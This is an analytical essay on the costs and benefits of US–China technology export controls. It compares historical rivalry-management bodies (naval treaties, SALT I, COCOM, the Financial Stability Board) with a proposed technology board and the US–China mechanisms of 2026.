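A complete break would cost much more. Long (2025) modelled a sudden end to American chip sales to China in *Decoupling Risks*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants few controls on chips. Long estimated that American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would together gain $62 billion, and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. If these estimates are roughly right, much of the research money that American chipmakers lost would go to competitors in friendly countries.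 A board with only American and Chinese members could do little about that, because its members could not decide what a Dutch or Korean company sells.

### What researchers and inventors lose

Aghion and colleagues measured how the American restrictions of 2018 affected Chinese science. They compared Chinese researchers who had often worked with Americans but not Europeans to those who had often worked with Europeans but not Americans. Citations to the first group's work fell by 6% relative to the second group's, and their papers in top journals fell by about 9%. The losses were largest for the best researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated. Researchers in the first group found other co-authors, but these were on average not as good.

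A rough calculation by Aghion and colleagues suggests that without the restrictions, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. They call the national effect "relatively modest" because Chinese science kept growing. That description seems too mild for a loss of 12,000 such papers in one year. However, the estimate is uncertain, and another study with a similar design found a considerably smaller effect on individual researchers.

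American science suffered too. Aghion and colleagues report that each affected American researcher in the life sciences lost about as much as each affected Chinese researcher, though fewer Americans were affected. Collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019 and has fallen since, according to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, a study by the Australian think tank ASPI. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) projects that if the United States cut itself off from all foreign science, its innovation productivity in 11 critical technologies would fall by 48%. No board would go that far, but the projection suggests that even the leading country has a lot to lose from restrictions on the spread of knowledge.

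Secrecy can change the direction of research for a long time. Gross compared companies by the share of their wartime patent applications that the government had made secret. Those with a high share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, some 15 years after the government lifted most of the secrecy orders. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. Some companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks the pattern fits a real change in research, because large companies could have relied on trade secrets more easily, yet the effect was weaker among them.

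Secrecy also delayed the spread of inventions. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none from secret patents did in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The length of secrecy also mattered. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), a summary of an earlier version of Gross's paper, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, which could stay secret for up to five years.

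But secrecy did what the government wanted, as new terms from the secret patents rarely appeared in other publications until after the war. A board considering whether to restrict a dangerous discovery would face the same trade-off, and this evidence suggests that it should set an early end date and give special attention to small companies.

### Do controls speed up the rival's own industry?

Critics of export controls often say they make China innovate faster. This could mean that Chinese companies do more research or that China ends up with better technology, and one can happen without the other. Suppose the best foreign AI chip scores 100 on a performance test and the best Chinese chip scores 50. While Chinese laboratories can buy the foreign chip, the Chinese one improves by 5 points a year. After a ban, they spend that money on Chinese chips instead, which then improve by 10 points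 a year. Chinese chipmaking advances twice as fast, but Chinese AI laboratories have worse chips than they could have bought without the ban for the next five years, and for longer if the foreign chip keeps improving.

The 2007 rule provides good evidence that controls can increase research. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported goods officials dropped from the draft rule. Imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss. The affected companies increased research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese companies that supplied them with controlled goods filed 361% more patent applications related to those goods.

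Studies of the Entity List are less consistent. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Decoupling?*, compared listed Chinese companies with unlisted ones that had similar patent records. After being put on the list, companies produced fewer and less influential patents, mainly because they lost American collaborators. The effect was smaller for companies with strong research of their own. Companies in fields that supply technology to the listed companies' fields patented slightly more, which fits the idea that controls help local suppliers. However, companies in fields that use that technology patented less.

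*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in listed companies' research spending between 2015 and 2022. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that listing reduced a company's revenue by 58%, its employment by 33% and its assets by 36%, but usually did not drive it out of business. The paper also cites several recent studies that found more innovation among listed companies.

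Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the rules. The 2007 rule cut off access to particular goods, and a company could respond by inventing replacements. The Entity List can cut a company off from American suppliers, customers and research partners all at once, which leaves the company with fewer resources for inventing anything.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation. Cao and colleagues judge quality by citations to patents filed at the American, European and international offices, but a company that can no longer sell in the United States has less reason to file there. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that Chinese applications at the US patent office fell by 9% to 40% in fields affected by American restrictions, and suggests that the shrinking American market was one cause. Some of the apparent decline in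 innovation may therefore be companies filing less in the United States.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the most commonly cited example of export controls backfiring in AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company built its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek's engineers made up for the weaker hardware with more efficient models and software. This is good evidence that controls can change the direction of research, but not good evidence that China can replace American chips, since DeepSeek was still using them.

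Supporters of the controls think computing power is still China's main constraint. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese technology founders have said so, and argues that the controls were only ever meant to slow China down. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reported in January that Huawei's best AI chip was still less powerful than Nvidia's, but that Chinese memory makers were quickly catching up with American and Korean competitors.

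Two papers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies find that the costs of export controls come later than the benefits. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls limit China's access to the most advanced technology in the short term but encourage public investment and purchases of Chinese equipment. *Designing Out U.S. Technology* concludes that within a few years the cost to American industry may outweigh the security benefit.

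But not all of China's progress is a response to controls. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traced the scientific papers behind Chinese patents. China's own share of that science rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025. It passed the American share in 2021, a year before the chip controls of October 2022, so the controls cannot explain that change. China was already becoming less dependent on American science, and probably would have continued to without the controls.

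Controls probably encourage Chinese companies to replace the restricted goods, while leaving many of the companies that needed those goods worse off for years. It is still unclear whether China will eventually have better technology than it would have had without controls. A board that updated thresholds could stop American companies from losing sales to Chinese products that already exist. It would have more trouble persuading Chinese companies to depend on American suppliers again, since the US government could later tighten the controls.

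### Would a calmer rivalry mean less research?

Governments also fund research because they fear rivals. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) reports that defence accounted for 57.2% of the US government's research spending in 2016. If a board eased tensions with China, Congress might cut this spending, and innovation could slow even though the board had restricted nothing.

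Government research funding can attract private research or displace it, for example by drawing engineers away from private projects. To find out which happens, Moretti and colleagues studied changes in defence budgets, which rise and fall with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government. These budget changes affect aerospace far more than textiles. They compared 26 industries across rich countries over 23 years, and also examined French companies. A 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5% to 6% more private research in the same industry or company. They estimate that private research in the United States was $85 billion higher than it would have been without defence research.

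The effect on productivity was much smaller. US defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, after the attacks of 11 September. Moretti and colleagues estimate that this raised annual productivity growth by only 0.005 percentage points. They caution that defence research may not be the most efficient way to encourage innovation.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, found even less benefit from defence research funding. They examined every major change in the research budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War. Private research rose after defence funding increased, but the gain later reversed, and there was little evidence of lasting productivity gains within 15 years. The defence estimates were too imprecise to rule out a benefit, and any benefit might take longer to appear. The estimated benefits of civilian research were much larger.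 A 1% increase in the stock of government research eventually raised productivity by about 0.2%, and the estimated annual return on civilian research was between 140% and 210%.

This seems to favour a calmer relationship in which governments move money from weapons to civilian science. But most of the extra civilian money in the study went to NASA, and the United States paid for the Moon landings largely to beat the Soviet Union. Rivalry may therefore produce civilian research that legislators would not otherwise fund. Better relations between the United States and China would probably put less funding at risk in frontier AI, because private companies pay for most of that work and would still compete with one another.

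### Applying the evidence to a board

Some of these findings should apply to a board because it would deal with the same kinds of companies and officials. Exporters will probably still avoid lawful sales when the rules are unclear, and agencies will still hesitate to lift restrictions. If a board cut scientific ties, researchers in both countries would probably be worse off.

Crosignani and colleagues measured a $130 billion loss when the government imposed controls, but lifting the controls would not necessarily restore all of it. Suppose a control costs an American toolmaker 100 Chinese customers, and 60 of them find Chinese suppliers. If a board then lifts the control, the toolmaker might win back the other 40 but few of the 60.

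The case for predictability is also largely untested. These studies compare companies under controls with companies free of them, so they don't show whether a predictable control does less damage than an equally strict but unpredictable one. Researchers could test this by checking whether companies with five-year licences spend more on research than similar companies with one-year licences for the same goods.

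The evidence also reveals little about the pace of frontier AI. Patents and citations can show whether a chemical company has changed direction, but they are less useful for AI laboratories, which keep many of their most important methods secret. A wartime secrecy order, which stopped a company from selling its invention, is a poor guide to the effects of a 60-day test.

Even a well-run board would leave many of the costs of export controls in place. Triolo and Qian want it to keep the restrictions that protect genuinely strategic technology, including those on the most advanced chips. The board would therefore have to reduce costs by removing outdated controls and clarifying rules, and nobody has estimated what share of the total cost these problems cause.

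## What did earlier bodies of this kind achieve?

Governments have never set up a body quite like the one Triolo and Qian propose. The nearest evidence comes from earlier attempts to manage rivalry over warships, missiles, exports and trade, and from one committee on banking. Each case should be judged both on whether the danger fell and on what happened to innovation.

| Case | Dates | Members | Powers |
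|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty** | 1922–1936 | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Capped large warships; no standing body |
| **COCOM** | 1949–1994 | United States, most NATO allies, Japan, later Australia | Agreed lists of goods to withhold; each member enforced them itself |
| **Incidents at Sea Agreement** | From 1972 | US and Soviet (later Russian) navies | Rules of conduct and a yearly review |
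| **SALT I and its commission** | From 1972; missile limits for five years | United States, Soviet Union | Capped missile launchers; the commission discussed compliance |
| **US–China economic dialogues** | 1983–2017 | Senior economic and trade officials, later diplomats too | Talks only |
| **Financial Stability Board** | From 2009 | Financial authorities of 24 countries and the European Union, plus international bodies | Assessments and peer reviews; nothing binding |

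### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the American aircraft carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes the crash as the culmination of nearly a decade of low passes, deliberate bumping and mock attacks. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two sides signed an agreement on 25 May 1972.

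The rules governed how crews behaved. Ships had to stay out of the other side's formations and use accepted signals when manoeuvring nearby. Crews could not simulate attacks, drop dangerous objects near ships or shine lights on a ship's bridge. Each navy would normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints went through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and the navies met every year to discuss them. The agreement did not directly affect the size or weapons of either fleet, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

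Incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to Pedrozo, who cites a retired American admiral. The later trend is less clear. Bogart's review of David Winkler's history *Incidents at Sea* reports that Winkler lists just over 300 incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. At 40 a year, the total would have passed 300 within eight years. Either the rate kept falling or the two counts use different definitions of an incident.

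Relations between Washington and Moscow were improving in 1972, which could explain the early drop. But the agreement kept working after relations worsened. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans complained of six violations in eight days around the landing ship *Harlan County*. Officials considered postponing that year's review. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that a legal adviser persuaded them to go ahead by arguing that the review was the proper place to seek redress. In Moscow, the Soviet hosts repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan, and the Americans turned down the lavish outings.

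The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels trying to recover the wreckage. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) quotes the commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that the harassment stopped after the Americans protested under the agreement.

John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a yearly meeting. American pilots had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. His account is persuasive because he opposed naval limits and was trying to expand the US fleet to 600 ships.

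The evidence is one-sided, however. McKinney (2019), in a review of the same book, points out that Winkler interviewed or wrote to almost every important American but used virtually no Russian sources. Soviet officers may have disagreed about who broke the rules. They also had their own reason to maintain the agreement. A member of the American delegation told Winkler that it gave the Soviet navy a direct relationship with the US Navy, which set the Soviet navy apart from the other Soviet services.

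This is the best example of managing rivalry without restraining technology. The danger of an accidental clash fell, and neither navy gave up a ship or a research programme. The Soviet navy commissioned the nuclear-powered cruiser *Kirov* in 1980, and the US Navy commissioned its first cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system in 1983. But those ships also show that the agreement did little to slow the arms race. Lacy (1991), in *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, concluded that the naval confidence-building measures governments could achieve were "marginal". That seems too harsh, since the agreement may have prevented a fatal collision between nuclear powers, but it is fair about the effect on the naval build-up.

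The agreement also worked only where each side accepted the other's right to be there. It applied on the high seas, where both navies wanted to sail freely. In early 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet-claimed waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships rammed both. At that summer's yearly review, the senior American, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed with a Soviet admiral that such voyages were needlessly provocative. The review helped with the dispute, but only after the collision. The two governments settled the legal question in 1989.

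The United States and China have had less success. In January 1998 they signed an agreement to consult each other on safety at sea. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days. The special meeting to discuss it took place more than five months later. Pedrozo opposes a US–China version of the 1972 agreement, partly because the two countries disagree about whether foreign forces may gather intelligence in the waters off China's coast. He also notes that most of the harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies, which a deal between navies would not cover.

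### SALT I and the Standing Consultative Commission

The day after the naval agreement, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Interim Agreement, together known as SALT I. The Interim Agreement capped launchers for long-range missiles for five years. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) gives the ceilings as 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine-based missiles for the United States, and 1,607 and 740 for the Soviet Union.

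The agreement did not count warheads. The United States had already begun to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, a technology known as MIRV. The Minuteman III entered service in 1970 with three warheads, and the submarine-launched Poseidon, which followed in 1971, could carry ten, according to the Naval Submarine League.

Putting several warheads on each missile made a first strike more tempting. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an even chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all 100 will destroy about 50 enemy missiles and have none of its own left. If every missile carries ten, the country can fire 20 and aim two warheads at each enemy silo. It will destroy about 75 missiles and still have 80 of its own. In Schelling's terms, this raises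 *h*, the gain from striking first. Missiles on submarines at sea reduced the danger, because neither side could find them all.

Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out of a deal would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger rejected a ban because they thought the new technology would give the United States an advantage. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement had confined the competition "to the area of technology", where he expected America to stay ahead.

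He was right about the total number of warheads for longer than the agreement lasted. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated in 1972 that the permitted American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet ones 3,700. Pentagon figures for January 1979, which also include weapons on bombers, were 9,200 American and 5,000 Soviet. By January 1981 the American total was 9,000 and the Soviet total had risen to 7,000. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) reproduces these figures but gives its own higher estimates for both countries.

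The American lead did not make Americans feel safe. The Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles from 1974, and the United States responded in the late 1970s and early 1980s with what Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, calls a massive military build-up. The build-up was driven by American planners' fear that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most of the US land-based force, a fear Podvig thinks was mistaken.

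William Hyland, who was close to Kissinger, later called the refusal to ban multiple warheads "the key decision in the entire history of SALT I". In his memoirs, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), he adds that a ban would have started a bloody fight within the administration and in Congress. The refusal therefore had a political cause, which a better forum for talks would not have removed.

The Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments set up in December 1972 to deal with questions about compliance, worked fairly well at first. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to private sessions in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call extra sessions. CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), a US government account released from the agency's files, lists eight sessions by May 1976. In the first three, the two sides worked out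 detailed procedures for dismantling surplus launchers and replacing old ones, which the governments signed in July 1974. Officials could raise a suspicious activity in the commission before anyone made a public accusation. The commission could also consider proposals for further limits, but the two governments left multiple warheads to separate negotiations.

Privacy helped only as long as leaders wanted to use the commission. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, describes how the Reagan administration played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, while public allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. Yet Winkler describes the yearly naval reviews of 1981 to 1983 as cordial. The same two governments ran both forums, so bad relations alone cannot explain the difference. Naval officers discussed specific manoeuvres that both sides wanted to stop, while the commission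 dealt with weapons at the centre of the rivalry. Accusations of cheating were also useful to politicians who opposed arms control.

SALT I slowed some weapons technology, such as missile defence, but left other kinds, such as multiple warheads, unrestricted. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, each side was limited to 200 missile interceptors, later cut to 100. The United States closed its only missile-defence site in 1976. Kieninger concludes that the Interim Agreement, the part of SALT I that covered offensive weapons, "spurred the arms race" in those weapons. The United States had been testing multiple warheads since 1968, so the agreement did not create them. But once neither side could add launchers, putting more warheads on each missile was the obvious way to get ahead.

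### The Washington Naval Treaty

Fifty years earlier, a cap on battleships had also moved money and effort elsewhere. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. The treaty limited battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers but not the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States were allowed.

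The treaty reduced the danger for a while. It stopped a battleship race that had resumed soon after the First World War, and with few exceptions the signatories built no new battleships for more than a decade. They competed in large cruisers instead, then agreed in London in 1930 to limit smaller warships too.

The treaty postponed the naval race but did not end the rivalry behind it. Japan's quarrel with the other powers over China remained unsettled, and many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Five years later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with aircraft from six carriers.

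The Washington Naval Treaty slowed innovation in battleships because designers had little chance to build and test new ones. Its effect on carriers was more complicated. The treaty let the United States convert two unfinished battlecruisers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, into carriers with flight decks about 866 feet long, according to the USS Midway Museum's *The Lexington and Saratoga*. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *When Naval Limits Increased Military Power* argues that the treaty strengthened its signatories' navies by pushing them towards carriers.

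The US Navy was already interested in big carriers before the treaty, so the treaty deserves only part of the credit for them. An official American design book of the period contains nine carrier designs, five of them for a large, purpose-built carrier that predated the treaty limits, according to Shipscribe, a naval history site. The treaty left the Navy with two large hulls it could no longer use for anything else, and probably made carriers an easier choice when money was short.

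The treaty also distorted carrier design. The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* used 66,000 tons of the American carrier allowance, which left 69,000 tons for new ships, according to *Carrier Evolution IV*. Planners wanted as many carriers as possible from the remainder, which was exactly enough for five ships of 13,800 tons. They designed the *Ranger* to that size, but it proved too small, and the navy built larger carriers afterwards. The treaty therefore redirected innovation more than it stopped it, but not always towards better ships.

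### COCOM

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc, and its lists covered China as well. Neither the Soviet bloc nor China was represented on the committee. Members had to agree unanimously on what to restrict, but the committee was informal and had no treaty basis, and each government wrote and enforced its own rules.

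This led to serious leaks. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer control systems. The allies discovered the sale only because a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal told COCOM. Experts disagreed about how much the machines had helped, since Soviet submarines were already becoming quieter.

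The members also disagreed about how strict to be. The United States set much tighter limits than its allies, who defined security differently and gave more weight to trade, according to the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. A Soviet buyer refused by an American company could sometimes buy a similar product from a European one. When that happened, the American company lost a sale and the control did little to hold back the Soviet Union.

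In 1987 a panel of the US National Academies estimated that US limits on high-tech exports had lost American companies $9.3 billion in sales in 1985 and the wider economy 188,000 jobs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. The panel had senior defence experience. Its chairman, Lew Allen, had been Air Force chief of staff, and its members included the former defence secretary Melvin Laird. It recommended ending the Pentagon's effective veto over technology sales and bringing American controls into line with those of the NATO allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

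The same newspaper reported that the controls had not significantly improved national security. The panel's own summary in the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* was more favourable. The panel found that controls were an appropriate response to Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology if the allies imposed them together, and that the United States had needed to strengthen them since the late 1970s. It mainly objected to controls that the United States imposed alone.

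Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the report. In defence of the controls, the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cited a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet acquisition of Western technology cost Western defence budgets between $20 billion and $50 billion a year. That estimate covers the damage from technology the Soviet Union obtained despite the controls, so subtracting $9.3 billion from it would not give the controls' net benefit. Their benefit depends on how much more technology the Soviet Union would have obtained without them, which neither figure measures.

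The National Academies panel did not measure lost innovation either. It reasoned that lower sales could mean less investment and fewer new products, and that companies might not develop a technology at all if they expected controls on it. It also warned that the controls could cause friction with allies and so interfere with joint work on weapons. Economists have since looked for these same mechanisms in the chip controls, with mixed results.

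COCOM probably slowed Soviet acquisition of some military technology, which may have made Western countries safer. But it was never meant to make the Soviet Union feel safer, and had no way to do so. It ended in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. For the Board of Technology Stability, it is a precedent for reviewing export controls but not for talks with a rival.

### The Financial Stability Board

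The G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, after the global financial crisis. The board looks for weaknesses in the financial system and coordinates the work of national authorities. Its decisions "shall not be binding", according to its *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), but members have committed to regular peer reviews, in which officials from other countries examine their policies. The board's *Peer Reviews* distinguishes reviews of a single country from thematic reviews, which check how well a standard is working across all members.

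Supporters of a technology board favor this model because technical officials do most of the work, no country gives up its authority, and the members can revise their standards as markets change. A common standard also removes part of the competitive pressure that makes AI companies skip tests. If every country makes its banks hold more capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses), no country's banks lose business by being careful.

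The Financial Stability Board's record is respectable but hard to measure. Large banks hold more capital than they did before the crisis, but a separate committee of regulators in Basel wrote the capital rules. In March 2023 Credit Suisse, which was on the board's list of globally important banks, nearly failed. Swiss authorities had a plan for winding down the bank under the board's standards, but arranged an emergency takeover by a rival instead. After 16 years, some members had still not done all they had agreed to do. In October 2025 the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, was still calling for full and timely implementation, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB issues letter and G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* (2025). The board's effect on financial innovation is even harder to identify, because national regulators write the binding rules.

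The United States, China and Russia all belong to the Financial Stability Board, so military rivals can sit on the same technical body. The analogy with AI fails mainly because these members all want each other's banks to stay sound, since losses can spread, but do not all want each other's AI to improve. Helping China make its banks safer therefore doesn't weaken the United States, but helping Chinese companies build more reliable AI might.

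Peer review is also easier in finance. A regulator can show foreign officials its rules and summary figures from its banks without revealing much of military value, but reviewers of an advanced AI model might need to see what it could do in a cyberattack. Bank regulators already have legal power over banks at home, so they can carry out a non-binding promise if they choose to. A technology board's members could make a similar promise about AI companies only if their own laws let them enforce it.

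### The US–China economic dialogues

In 1983, the United States and China began the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, which held regular high-level meetings between their trade officials on economic disputes. By November 2015, when the American commerce secretary and trade representative met a Chinese vice premier in Guangzhou, broader talks had overshadowed the commission, according to The Diplomat's *US, China Talk Intellectual Property, Market Access at Trade Dialogue* (2015).

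Those broader talks grew out of a complaint much like Triolo and Qian's. US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson thought the US-China relationship was stuck in perhaps a hundred scattered, low-level exchanges that nobody was coordinating. In 2006 he helped launch the Strategic Economic Dialogue, which the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED)* describes as a top-down effort to work on long-term problems while also producing quick results. The Obama administration added foreign policy in 2009 and renamed it the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. It met every year until 2016.

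The Strategic and Economic Dialogue gave officials a regular occasion to raise problems, including the response to the financial crisis, but it did not resolve the main disputes over Chinese subsidies, market access and intellectual property. One explanation is that it was too large. In the South China Morning Post's *Building a better table*, a Chinese critic complained that more than 100 senior officials could not talk in depth in such a short session. In the same article, the political scientist Victor Shih defended the dialogue as an automatic way to discuss a wide range of issues.

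The next round of talks suggests that size was not the main problem. In April 2017 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a 100-day plan for intensive talks on a small set of trade issues. The plan produced a few specific promises, including China's promises to let foreign-owned companies provide credit ratings and to begin licensing American electronic payment systems. But the talks did not change how the two countries solved problems, according to CSIS's *No Rabbits Pulled Out of Hats at the Comprehensive Economic Dialogue* (2017). When officials met in July for a new Comprehensive Economic Dialogue, they could not agree on a joint statement.

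The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.–China Economic Relationship* partly blamed the timing, since a Communist Party congress was approaching in China. Jia Qingguo of Peking University explained in Carnegie Endowment's *US and Chinese Scholars Take on the US China Economic Dialogue* (2017) that the two sides' positions were too far apart. Jia still expected a compromise rather than a trade war because the stakes were so high, but the trade war began the following year.

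Jia's explanation is more convincing because a crowded forum and a focused one both failed to settle the same disputes. Better coordination can help governments find a deal that both would accept, but such a deal may not exist. The Board of Trade agreed in 2026 and a technology board could face the same problem. The dialogues did not restrict research, so they show that governments can hold talks without impeding innovation, but not that such talks make a rivalry much safer.

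### What separates the successes from the failures

The Incidents at Sea Agreement succeeded partly because neither navy wanted a collision and both crews knew when one happened. The navies could argue about blame, but they didn't need an inspector to find the damage. Many AI dangers are harder to detect. If a company skips two weeks of safety tests, its rivals may never find out. An attack by runaway AI agents is more like a collision at sea because the victim will usually notice it eventually, though it may take much longer to learn who was responsible.

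An admiral at the naval reviews who accepted a complaint could also have new orders sent to the fleet. American and Chinese officials on a technology board would have much less control over engineers at private AI companies. Pedrozo's objection about fishing boats applies here too, because an incident agreement that covered only government AI systems would leave out most of the systems likely to cause an incident.

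It helped that the navies' meetings had a narrow agenda. The Americans kept the 1980 review separate from the dispute over Afghanistan, and never had to decide whether to trade safer distances between ships for grain shipments. Triolo and Qian's proposal would give up this advantage by putting chips, minerals and AI safety on one agenda, as the economic dialogues did with currencies, trade and finance.

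The arms treaties had the opposite weakness. They limited the weapons that rivals feared most, but each limit increased the value of whatever it left out. SALT I's limit on launchers made extra warheads more useful, and the Washington treaty's limit on battleships encouraged navies to build cruisers and carriers. A cap on one measure of AI capability could have the same effect, as Kaplan expects of a limit on perplexity. The Washington treaty still did better than SALT I, because for more than a decade it stopped most construction of the ships its signatories feared most.

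None of the six cases greatly reduced the fear of being overtaken while leaving countries completely free to innovate. The naval rules of 1972 did not restrict innovation and made accidents less likely, but both sides continued their arms build-up against each other. The Washington treaty reduced the fear for a time by stopping the construction of a whole class of ships. Six cases are too few to prove that no body could do both, but they suggest that a technology board would have its best chance if it focused on a short list of dangerous incidents, discussed by people with the authority to prevent more of them.

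## What have the US–China mechanisms of 2026 changed?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On paper, the channel is close to the narrow kind of body that worked for the American and Soviet navies. It came out of three meetings between Trump and Xi, which also produced two economic boards and a dialogue on AI.

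| Meeting | Trade and investment | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | Leaders charter a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment | Leaders agree that their governments should hold talks |
| **Washington, 23–25 September** | Both boards begin work and the governments agree on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods in each direction | Governments establish a dialogue and agree to set up an incident channel |
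| **Shenzhen, 19 November** | Leaders discuss trade but announce no Board of Trade deal | Leaders agree that humans must be involved in military decisions, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent |

### Two boards for ordinary goods

*President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House fact sheet on the Beijing meeting, describes the two boards as the cornerstone of the agreement. The Board of Trade would manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", and the Board of Investment would be a forum for discussing investment. *China and US agree to establish trade and investment councils* (Xu, Ji and Wu, 2026) reports that China also presented its side of the trade board as a place to discuss problems, and agreed in principle to match American tariff cuts.

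Few people outside the two governments knew how the boards would work. Evenett (2026), in *The Missing Deliverable*, found no public document setting out the Board of Trade's remit or procedures, so the paper relied on interviews with two American officials. Both officials mentioned $30 billion of imports, but it was unclear whether they meant American imports from China or trade in both directions.

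The Washington meeting settled the figure at $30 billion in each direction, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The board also started a working group on barriers to farm trade. But the governments had still not finalized the recommended tariff cuts by the time of the Shenzhen meeting.

The goods on the Chinese side include some farm products, and those on the American side are mostly consumer goods. The disputes of 2025 were about chips, minerals and lists of banned companies, so the board could do its job fully without addressing any of them. Its work might still give both countries something to lose in a new trade war, but not very much. If the agreement cut tariffs by 10 percentage points, importers in each country would save about $3 billion a year. A government that thought a chip control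 was essential to its security would not give it up for savings of that size.

The White House's fact sheets cover rare earths separately from the boards. In May China promised to address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about China's limits on selling rare-earth processing equipment. In September the two countries were still working on the shortages, with the vague goal of returning shipments to "appropriate levels".

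### Has anyone taken up the technology board?

Triolo and Qian proposed their Board of Technology Stability in July, between the first two meetings, to cover the technologies that the Board of Trade leaves out. Neither government appears to have adopted it, though officials may have discussed it privately. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results from Washington, mentions the Board of Trade, the AI dialogue and minor items such as two pandas for Zoo Atlanta, but no technology board.

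Some parts of the proposal exist anyway. Bessent has led much of the US work on both trade and AI, close to the role Triolo and Qian wanted for the Treasury Secretary. The dialogue is supposed to cover testing of advanced models. But the two governments have not announced a permanent technical head or a standing review of export controls, the parts of the plan meant to stop one office from surprising another.

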